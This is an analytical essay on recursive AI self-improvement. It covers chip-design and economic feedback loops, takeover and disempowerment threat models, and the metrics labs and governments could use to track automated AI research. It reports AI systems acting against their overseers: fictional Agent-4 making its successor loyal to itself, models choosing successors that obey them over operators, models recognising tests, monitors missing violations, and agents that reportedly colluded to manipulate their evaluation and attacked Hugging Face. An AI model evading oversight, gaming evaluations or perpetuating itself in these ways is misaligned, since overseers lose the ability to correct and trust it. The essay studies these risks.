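According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, AI is helping to cut chip-design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took about nine months to bring Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. Broadcom has decades of experience, so it is hard to say how much of the speedup came from AI.

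AI agents have also done more autonomous work, mostly on designs that have not yet been manufactured. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a system of agents that spent 80 hours taking an accelerator from concept to physical layout. The accelerator is for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the working memory a language model uses while generating text. The system's predecessor, from around December, needed very precise specifications and had a poor grasp of timing (whether signals arrive when the circuit needs them). In November, Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reported on Frostbite, a processor whose designers put its performance per watt at 4.59 times that of an in-order core. The figure fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. An in-order core is a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly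 in sequence, so it is a fairly weak baseline, and the tests took place before manufacture.

The best agent on a chip-design benchmark from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents scored only 16.6%, The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports. The agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1. The low score suggests that agents are far from replacing a design team, but it doesn't mean that they are useless to engineers, since ChipAgents made the test difficult on purpose and sells tools for the same work.

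Chip design suits self-improvement in one respect, because simulators can check much of a design automatically. But a fault the simulator misses can take months and a new manufacturing run to fix, whereas a lab can reverse a bad software change in minutes. Training data are also scarce, since most real designs are trade secrets. OpenAI has approached this problem by partnering with Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software. Uko (2026) describes their plan for a specialised model that operates the design tools in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

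Faster chip design shortens only part of the loop. If manufacture, testing and installation take another year, cutting design from 21 months to 9 shortens each round from 33 months to 21. The loop then runs about 1.6 times as fast, and even instant design would leave a year between rounds. But a better design improves every chip made from it, so one round can be worth much more than a typical software improvement.

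### Power, parts and capital

The scarcest input limits how many AI chips can be made and used. An AI accelerator combines a processor with fast memory in a packaging step that few factories can perform, and running it requires a building, cooling and electricity. If processor output doubles while the supply of suitable memory grows by 30%, the number of complete accelerators can grow by only about 30%. AI could help with each input, but it would have to help with all of them, at companies that may adopt it much more slowly than an AI lab does.

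A loop that needs more electricity depends on people who have no stake in it. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. A software loop running in existing buildings would not need local residents' permission.

None of these limits has to stop growth soon. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can all probably continue until 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy, a loss of investor confidence and strict regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. But these trends could continue without being self-sustaining. The growth in chips, for example, has depended on capital from outside the AI industry.

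The case for treating money as feedback is weakest for investors' capital. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs' budgets come mostly from investors, who base their funding on what they expect future models to earn. Those expectations can run ahead of revenue and speed up the loop, or collapse and break it while the models are still improving. In an interview quoted in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if he bought $1 trillion worth of computing for 2027 because he expected revenue to grow tenfold, and it grew only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt. Companies have to order computing long before they know what the next model will earn, so even one with an excellent product can't safely reinvest as fast as its own forecasts would justify.

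How much investors should be willing to pay depends on how much AI eventually adds to the economy, and economists disagree widely about this. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's forecast of less than 2% extra American GDP over ten years with forecasts of more than 30% growth every year. In their own simulation model, GATE, AI sets off rapid growth more easily than they had expected and justifies much larger investment, though this helps a lab only if the growth comes before its bills are due.

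Some people also expect a shortage of customers to slow the loop, but *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a good reason to doubt that this would be a hard limit. A lab looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease could pay other AI systems to build a data centre, and those systems could pay others to mine the copper, so a lot of industry could develop before any patient bought anything. The essay's stronger argument is that all this activity would still depend on power grids, property law, clinical trials and resolving disputes about acceptable risk. AI might speed up many of these, but usually only after the institutions involved agreed to change.

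### Broad automation or research first

The economic channels could be important even if they are slow. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work, and that the larger economy this creates will then pay for more computing power, a process they call a "general automation explosion". American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 points of that to research and development. About half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

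They also doubt that AI could automate research before most other jobs. They judged that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 tasks needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others required handling samples, using equipment or planning long studies. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so they expect several waves of labour market disruption before research takes off.

Their growth figures are persuasive about the past, but they measure what research contributed when researchers were scarce and expensive, not what millions more would achieve. The medical scientist is also a poor guide to AI research, where the experiments run on computers. So far, events have mostly gone against the order they predicted. By 2026 AI had sped up work at the leading labs considerably, while most other firms had noticed little effect.

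*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research may be automated before much other work. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them pays even if the AI is expensive too. Their work tolerates failure because one excellent idea makes up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few regulations require a person to do the research, and AI companies understand the job and own years of records about it. The reply adds that Erdil and Barnett overlook the chip-design loop, which could strengthen the software loop before the whole economy is automated. It also argues that research could matter more to the balance of power between countries even if broad automation added more to GDP.

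The case that the software loop would finish first depends mainly on timing. Forethought argues that a software explosion might produce dramatically better AI within months. A factory started on the first day would still be under construction. In that case, chips, power and capital would determine where the explosion started and who owned the computers it ran on, but would have little influence on its course.

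Erdil and Barnett reply that research needs experiments as well as ideas. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if the same figure held between researchers and experimental compute, a software explosion would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient. At the recent rate of a threefold improvement each year, that is about two years' progress. Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, assume that software has far more room to improve. Both sides can accept that the software loop is the fastest, but they disagree about how far it can go before further progress requires more chips.

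## How does the danger change with the boundary?

How far the software loop can run before it needs more chips also affects who could become dangerous. A long run might put one lab, or even one model, far ahead of everyone else. After a short run, progress would still be spread across many companies and their suppliers, and the danger would come from their combined actions, which might never include an attack.

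Any such danger is a chain of steps, and evidence for one step gives little support to the next. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require separate arguments for how a failure starts, how it spreads, why people fail to stop it and why they can't recover. They also distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose their influence over the long-term future.

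| Boundary | Who gains capability | Over whom | Rough speed | A step that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One AI system | Its makers, then everyone | Days to months | The model outgrows its makers without their noticing |
| Lab | A few people, or the lab's models | Rivals, governments, the public | Months to a few years | A lead in research turns into power |
| Ecosystem | AI systems generally, with none in front | The people who used to decide | Years | People who see the harm fail to take control back |
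| Economy | AI systems and whoever owns them | Workers and voters | Years to decades | Governments fail to share out the gains |

The speeds are guesses based on how long each loop takes to turn.

### One model against its makers

In the oldest version of the threat, a model improves itself until its makers no longer understand it, pursues a goal they did not intend, and gathers enough resources that they can't switch it off. A capable planner might seek more computing power and continued operation without any malice, because both help with almost any objective. Sienicki and Sienicki add that whether a capable system behaves this way depends on the system and its constraints. The conditions they discuss for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI include capability, access to the outside world, an ability to persist, and weak safeguards.

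Self-improvement is the least supported step. Published systems that rewrite themselves still get their base model, evaluator and chips from outside. To surpass its makers, a model would need much more of their computing power, and they would have a good chance of noticing.

A sceptic can fairly reject that step, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that scaling alone might produce a system somewhat above human level. If that system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not want, it would be just as hard to control. Drawing the boundary around the model therefore identifies what would do the harm, but hides that most of the capability would come from the lab.

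### A company that pulls ahead in private

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By mid-2027 it has automated most of its research and is progressing ten times as fast as it would without AI. It then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, while the public has seen only weaker models. Agent-4 doesn't share the goals the staff tried to give it, and it sets out to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

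In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps using Agent-4 despite evidence of misalignment, because a Chinese rival is close behind, and people permanently lose control. In the other, the company slows down and builds safer models, and a small committee ends up controlling superintelligent AI. The endings illustrate two dangers at the lab boundary, since power could pass to the models or to the few people who command them.

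In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Any story that detailed is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If it had ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, all ten would happen only about 11% of the time. The scenario is more useful for showing how the steps connect than for predicting that they will all happen. Its timing also looks demanding, because going from the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic in October 2026 to a tenfold pace by mid-2027 would take another fivefold increase in about eight months.

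Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes the human version of the danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people can refuse. A workforce of capable AI systems would remove that check. Forethought sets out three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody could secretly train a loyalty into systems that others then rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Exclusive access is most closely tied to a fast loop inside one lab, because the best model is then always one that outsiders don't have yet.

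A strong objection today is that a company's leaders don't command an army, and good advice from an AI doesn't give them one. They would have to turn their lead into control over weapons, money or officials, and the people who now control these would resist. The objection would be weaker once a government had put the company's models into its ministries and armed forces, because the models would bring any hidden loyalty with them.

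A human coup attempt could give an AI the chance to take over, so preventing one wouldn't necessarily leave more room for the other. As a reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented, plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the seizure of power, and they couldn't easily bring in other people to check those systems. A misaligned model would then have an excellent chance to take power for itself.

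### What a three-month lead is worth

Both lab dangers require a lead that outsiders can't close in time. Suppose one lab repeats exactly what the leading lab did three months earlier, and the leader's pace doubles every quarter. The table measures progress in months of work at the original pace.

| End of quarter | Leader's pace | Leader's total progress | Follower's total progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
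| First | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 4 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Fourth | 8 | 45 | 21 | 24 |

The follower stays three months behind on the calendar, but by the end of the year that delay amounts to two years of ordinary progress. To keep the gap at three months of ordinary progress, the follower would have to cut its delay to about 11 days. Copying is unlikely to be that quick, since a new training run alone takes much longer. *AI 2027* describes rivals three to nine months behind a company moving at ten times the normal pace. If the company had kept up that pace for the whole period, the rivals would be two and a half to seven and a half years of ordinary progress behind.

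This result requires continuing acceleration. If AI doubled both labs' pace once but sped them up no further, the gap would settle at six months' worth of progress.

The calendar delay also limits how long the leader's advantage lasts. If the leader runs out of chips or ideas at the end of the fourth quarter, the follower catches up completely three months later. The leader has to use its advantage within those three months, or at least get far enough that its rivals can't undo what it has done.

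So a loop inside one lab gives it a decisive lead only if the loop stays above the threshold for several doublings and rivals learn slowly from the leader. In the earlier example of three labs that share their gains, one lab's lead almost vanished within two rounds. The research lead must also bring broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capability, and under that distinction a lab could be two years ahead at making training cheaper but only slightly ahead at strategy or weapons design.

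Computer security seems to be the field where a research lead is most likely to turn into power. Anthropic reports that in its first weeks of use, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software. The company used the model to help repair them. A company that kept such a list secret would have had a means of attack without first building a factory. That falls far short of ruling a country, but it makes the sceptic's general point about converting research into power less reassuring.

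### Does misalignment pass to the successor?

Misaligned models can gain power over several generations, as they do in *AI 2027*, only if their misalignment survives each replacement. A successor trained from scratch inherits no weights, so the older model's aims could reach it only through what the older model contributed, such as training data, code, tests and decisions about the training run.

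Jack Clark argues that small failures could add up. In The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he calculates that a 99.9% accurate alignment method falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. At one generation every four months, 50 generations would take nearly 17 years, or 20 months if research went ten times as fast.

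The calculation assumes that no error is ever corrected and that the error rate never changes. If tests caught nine errors in ten, reliability would still be about 95% after 500 generations. But a slightly misaligned model might make a worse mistake when it trained the next one. An error rate that began at 0.1% and doubled each generation would pass 50% in the tenth. The result depends much more on whether something corrects the errors than on the initial 99.9%. Anthropic leaves open whether rare misalignment in today's models will become more frequent and harder to understand as they build successors, or whether the models will find solutions that people have missed.

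Experiments show that some flaws do persist. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the self-editing system mentioned earlier. Roesner and Kohno added tasks to its benchmark in which websites used security certificates they had issued to themselves. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. This is clear evidence that flaws can be inherited, though this one was a written instruction, which a reviewer could have found and deleted.

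In another experiment in the same survey, nobody planted a flaw, but agents that learned from records of their own harmless, completed tasks still became more likely to take unsafe actions. Learning from refusals made them safer but also made them refuse too many legitimate requests. Self-improvement can also make agents safer. A method called ReSI promoted the candidate with the largest safety gain among those that met minimum standards for following instructions and helping with harmless requests. It accepted between one and three rounds of changes for each of four models. Pu and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question how well such requirements hold up over longer sequences of updates.

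A hidden channel would be more worrying than a written instruction. In 2025 researchers reported "subliminal learning", in which a model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to prefer cats too. No reviewer could filter out the preference by reading the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights, a technique called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After one such LoRA run, the second model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely way for a model to control its successor, at least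 by accident.

A model might also try to pass itself on deliberately. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether this depends on what a model takes "I" to mean. They trained copies of five open models to describe themselves as one of several things, including their weights, the current running process, their whole model family, their goal or their preferences. The training examples only stated an identity and expressed no wishes or values. They then asked each model how to set up a more capable successor.

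| What the model takes itself to be | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model over the operator | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models mostly stayed with the operator when their supposed self could not carry over to a successor, but when it could, they chose to make the successor their own continuation almost half the time. In a separate test, the trained models usually gave extra weight to their own idea of the self when preparing a successor's training data. Where a model draws the boundary of its self may therefore affect how it treats the next model, even if nobody has taught it to care about survival.

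The experiment measures choices between written options, and none of the models could act on its choice. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, on a small set of examples. A successor that continued an obedient model might also be obedient, so the figures for continuation are less alarming than the 8–17% of answers that put the model above its operator. Untrained models almost always chose the operator, which is the best evidence here for the sceptic.

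Developers can influence what passes on. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found low rates of misalignment in models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI, regardless of the stage of training at which the text was included. Overall, the evidence shows that particular flaws can last for several rounds and that some models prefer to reproduce themselves when asked, but none of these experiments follows an unwanted aim through a series of models trained from scratch. The story of Agent-4 and Agent-5 is possible on this evidence, but it would probably require Agent-4 to try to pass on its aims and the lab's checks to fail.

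### Losing control with nobody in the lead

If the loop runs through the whole ecosystem, dangerous ability might not belong to any one system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how general intelligence could emerge from many limited agents. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. None could have produced the report alone. Enough such combinations, perhaps with a few people hired for narrow jobs, could cover most of what humans can do. The network might reach that point without anyone noticing, because every test examines one agent at a time. It could also reach it suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work.

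Such a network spreads responsibility as well as skill. If the report led to a bank's collapse, each agent's developer could show that its own agent had worked properly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might keep handing over decisions. A firm lets AI approve its purchases and saves time. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business, and firms then let the AI choose suppliers and plan investments. Each step makes sense for the firm that takes it, and firms that insist on close human supervision gradually disappear. AI labs face the same pressure. Anthropic's use of Claude to review code is a step away from human review, even if Claude catches many bugs.

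Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence large institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions can't function without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, whatever its leaders want. People have never had to rely on voting and buying alone, so nobody knows how well these would work if institutions no longer needed human labour.

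Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, people lose influence over decades without organising, rebelling or changing their minds, which has little precedent. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Local campaigns have already stopped data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance too, but think that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion against it. Jedlička seems right that the outcome is far from settled. However, a firm's decision to let software approve purchases is made internally, so it is harder to see and oppose than a data centre, and it may not seem worth a protest.

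Handing over decisions is also reversible as long as people can replace the systems and change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as disempowerment in the serious sense only when no realistic way back remains. The gradual chain therefore needs an explanation of why people would lose the ability to reverse the handover. The most convincing explanation is dependence. A country whose hospitals and power grid had run on AI for twenty years might no longer have the staff to run them without it.

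Spreading the self-improvement loop across more developers should make a sudden takeover by one system or company less likely, because rivals with similar abilities can defend themselves. But it also creates more chances to build something dangerous. If ten labs each had an independent 5% chance of producing a model that would try to seize power, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. Containing any such model would then depend on the other labs' models.

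Those other models might not be very independent. Labs share methods, and many agents may be copies of the same base model. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies could cooperate more smoothly, with fewer conflicting aims. That would also help them collude, and one flaw could appear in all of them at once. If the systems started to cause harm, no single company could stop it by switching off its own. A distributed loop therefore protects much better against a rogue leader than against a shared mistake or a slow loss of control.

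### When institutions can't keep up

An economy-wide loop creates a danger even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they serve people because people have money to spend. If AI replaced most workers, most income would go to the machines' owners, and firms would focus more on what those owners or the machines needed. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

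People could lose influence while becoming richer. If output grew tenfold while wages fell from 60% of income to 10%, total wages would still rise by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, since people would have more money than before but direct much less of the economy. If wages fell to 5% of income instead, total wages would drop by a sixth. Competition from AI companies for land and energy could also make housing and food more expensive. Some people might then be unable to meet basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly traces a gradual loss of control through displaced labour. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the technology exists, by ensuring that people's needs are still met.

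The usual reply is that workers displaced by earlier machines moved to new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI might also do whatever new mental work appeared. They add that the damage could begin early, because people have less reason to spend years learning a profession they expect AI to take over. Judging by the survey of executives cited earlier, most firms show little sign of this so far.

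A better argument for the sceptic is that slow institutions also slow AI down. Anthropic observes that more intelligence can't bring elections forward from the dates a constitution sets, or shorten the decades of use needed to learn a drug's long-term effects. An industry that needs licences, buildings and public trust won't change in a year just because a lab's models improve every week. But a firm can hand its office work to AI as soon as the software is good enough, while a new system of taxes and benefits has to pass through a legislature and may take many years to work well. People are most exposed where the laws that would protect them change slowly and firms can adopt AI quickly.

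Governments may also have to deal with the conflict before the unemployment. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, even if superintelligence never arrives. If he is right, a widespread belief that AI will soon make workers unnecessary could bring down a government or start a war over chips while most people still have their jobs.

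## What warning signs does each boundary show or hide?

An indicator of AI progress can give a false alarm by suggesting self-sustaining acceleration that isn't happening, or it can look normal after such acceleration has begun. Which mistake is more likely depends partly on whether the indicator covers one model, one lab, the whole field or the economy.

### Thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish safety frameworks, which list abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. All three include AI research among these abilities. The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025, and the threshold in Anthropic's policy as of October 2026.

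| Threshold | What has to happen | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to each researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | One agent's ability, or the lab's pace |
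| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A team's work and its cost |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Pace of progress |
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | The lab's pace |

OpenAI has now judged one model to be at its High level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level and GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the evaluations for it. Anthropic has said only that it may soon meet its own threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

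Companies give these ratings to models, but most of the thresholds measure what happens in a lab that uses the model. The same model would speed up research more at a company with plenty of chips and good tools. Rating models one at a time can also understate what they do together. If a lab had Astra plan experiments and Sol carry them out, Sol's rating would not reflect its contribution to the result.

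A bigger problem is that the thresholds measure how much AI helps, whereas self-sustaining acceleration depends on how that help changes from round to round. Suppose one lab's pace rises from 1.2 to 1.5 to 1.9 times its 2024 level without adding staff or chips. It stays below a threshold of 2, although each increase is larger than the last. Another lab, whose pace falls from 2.4 to 2.2 to 2.1, stays above the threshold even though its progress is slowing.

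A lab's use of AI can also differ from what AI is able to do. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. They note that a lab might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. A test of ability would then give a warning well before the lab's pace changed. The pace could also change first, since a lab can speed up a great deal with models that can't replace anyone.

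Tests of ability have their own weaknesses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing tests cover software engineering and few cover choosing which ideas to pursue, the skill that might hold the loop back longest. Some questions come from public sources and may have leaked into training data, which would inflate scores. Tests can also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so those tests could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

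Models also increasingly recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, raised this with the prime minister in November 2026. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, despite the testers' attempts to disguise them. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can no longer assume this, because a model with a reason to look weak or harmless could tell when to do so.

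### What a lab can count

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research inside a company. They cover how much of the work AI does, how fast the research progresses, and how well people can still oversee the research.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI-research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the compute needed for a fixed level of performance |
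| Surveys | How staff use AI and how much they think it helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; what the lab uses its compute for; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

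Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If a lab's AI raises the number of code changes that need checking from 1,000 to 3,000 a week, and staff raise the number they check from 900 to 1,200, the gap grows from 100 changes a week to 1,800 even though staff are checking a third more. Automation can also narrow the gap, for example if better models make fewer mistakes or give researchers more time for review.

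According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and an automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts. People looked at about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Most flags may be trivial, so we can't tell how large the gap in human review is without knowing how many of the unread transcripts contained serious problems.

Using a second AI as a monitor helps only if it judges well. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning made bad actions sound justified. Labs can't assume that more information makes a monitor more reliable, which is a good reason to run such experiments on the systems they actually use.

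Incidents are hard to count because a lab can only count those it notices. According to ai-monitor, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days in July 2026 to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in, so a count of known incidents would have been zero on each of those five days.

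Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. Fewer recorded defects are good news if people review as much as before, but not if they have stopped looking. A rise in defects matters more if AI is also making more of the high-stakes decisions. A shrinking research staff could mean that AI has taken over their work or just that the company is short of money.

The metrics could also show whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. If AI doubled the pace of capabilities research but raised the pace of safety research by only 20%, the lab's overall pace would not show that safety was falling behind. Chan and colleagues think companies could start measuring this fairly easily by comparing test scores and staff surveys for the two kinds of work. They warn that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure.

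### What labs disclose

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists data Anthropic already publishes on staff productivity, AI's role in development and people's ability to oversee agents and intervene. OpenAI has published similar data on productivity, the speed of experiments and how often people step in. Chan and colleagues cite Google's best-known figure, its statement that AI generates half of the company's new code. This figure is much less specific because it covers far more than AI research.

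Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of these metrics would lead it to limit automation, and Chan and colleagues don't offer a cut-off either. This is understandable, since nobody knows what share of AI-led research is too high, but it means that the numbers can rise for months without anyone having to decide whether they are alarming. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that Anthropic's share of AI-led work went from 1% to 26% in five months. Such a share can't show any further strengthening of the feedback once it reaches 100%.

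Cunningham and colleagues want data they could plug directly into the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The largest unknowns on their list are how quickly each lab's algorithmic efficiency grows, how the lab divides its research spending, and how much its models contribute to technical advances. The paper's two co-authors from METR say recent releases from Anthropic and OpenAI contain a lot of useful data, but that the labs could share many more facts.

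Growth in algorithmic efficiency is the most valuable of these, because the calibration described earlier depends heavily on it. It is probably also the most secret. Anthropic removed its own estimates from METR's public assessment.

How a lab divides its spending would indicate how much each input matters. Cunningham and colleagues want separate figures for people, data, experimental compute and inference for research, meaning the compute that runs AI researchers. If a lab spends its money well, an input's share of spending is a rough guide to its elasticity. If inference takes 5% of research spending, for example, running 10% more AI researchers would add about 0.5% to the lab's research effort, compared with about 3% if the share were 30%. The guide is imperfect because a lab that can't buy as many chips as it wants may divide its money differently, but it would still be better than the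 current practice of guessing from staff surveys.

The share of advances made by AI can be misleading if every advance counts equally. If, in one year, AI finds nine changes that each cut training compute by 1%, and a person finds one that halves it, AI has made 90% of the advances. But its nine changes together save only about 9%, compared with the person's 50%. A lab should weight each advance by how much it improves efficiency. Even then, some advances will have no single author, because a person suggested the idea and an agent made it work.

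### What a government would need to see across the field

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, is an introduction to AI that helps build AI and to the evidence that would help governments and the public track it. It warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. It also says that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models shapes the next one more.

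These warnings imply that a government would need more than test scores, which don't show whether testers are keeping up with new models. It would also need to know when a lab first used a model internally, how long testing took and which models helped to build the successor. If a lab brings out a new model every eight months and testing takes three, testers finish five months before the next model arrives. If the interval falls to two months, the next model arrives before they have finished testing the last.

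The dates matter because labs use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, according to ai-monitor's summary of the letter. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball argues that automated research could speed up progress dramatically without most of the public or policymakers noticing, especially early on. He adds that commentators might even conclude that the promised acceleration had failed to arrive.

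Gaps between models are easier to observe, but they can mislead because a shorter lag can hide a wider gap in ability. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the whole field had doubled its pace in the meantime, the new lag, five and a half months at the midpoint, would represent eleven months of progress at the old pace, compared with eight for the old lag.

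A government can't tell from the field's pace or its gaps how much labs learn from each other, so it would also need records like those suggested earlier, showing which advances each lab took from outside.

### When every lab passes its own test

Suppose three labs each have a reproduction number of 0.4 and receive 0.35 from each of the other two. The feedback inside a single lab would eventually raise its growth rate to 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Each lab correctly reports that its own models have not doubled its pace and that it could not keep accelerating by itself.

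If all three labs improve by one unit, then in the next round each gains 0.4 from its own improvement and 0.7 from the other two, for a total of 1.1. Gains across the network therefore grow from round to round, although every lab has passed its test.

The 0.7 appears in each lab's records as papers, tools, models and new staff from outside the lab. If a lab estimates how much slower it would have been without its own models, it leaves all of this out. If it measures its total pace, it will see the increase but may conclude that the field is having a productive year. Anthropic's threshold concerns progress plausibly due to AI, which could in principle include AI at rival companies, but Anthropic could hardly tell which of its rivals' ideas came from AI without seeing their records.

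Averaging every lab's results would not fix the mistake, because the average of three reproduction numbers of 0.4 is still 0.4. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals protect trade secrets and would help track spending or incidents, but they would not reveal a takeoff that runs between companies. Detecting one would require someone with access to the separate reports to work out how improvements travel from one lab to another.

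### When more chips look like self-improvement

The opposite mistake is to see feedback in a jump that came from buying chips. If each doubling of training compute or of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a lab's record might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of training compute | 1 | 3 | 0 |
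| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rise in score | 9 points | 18 points | 13.5 points |

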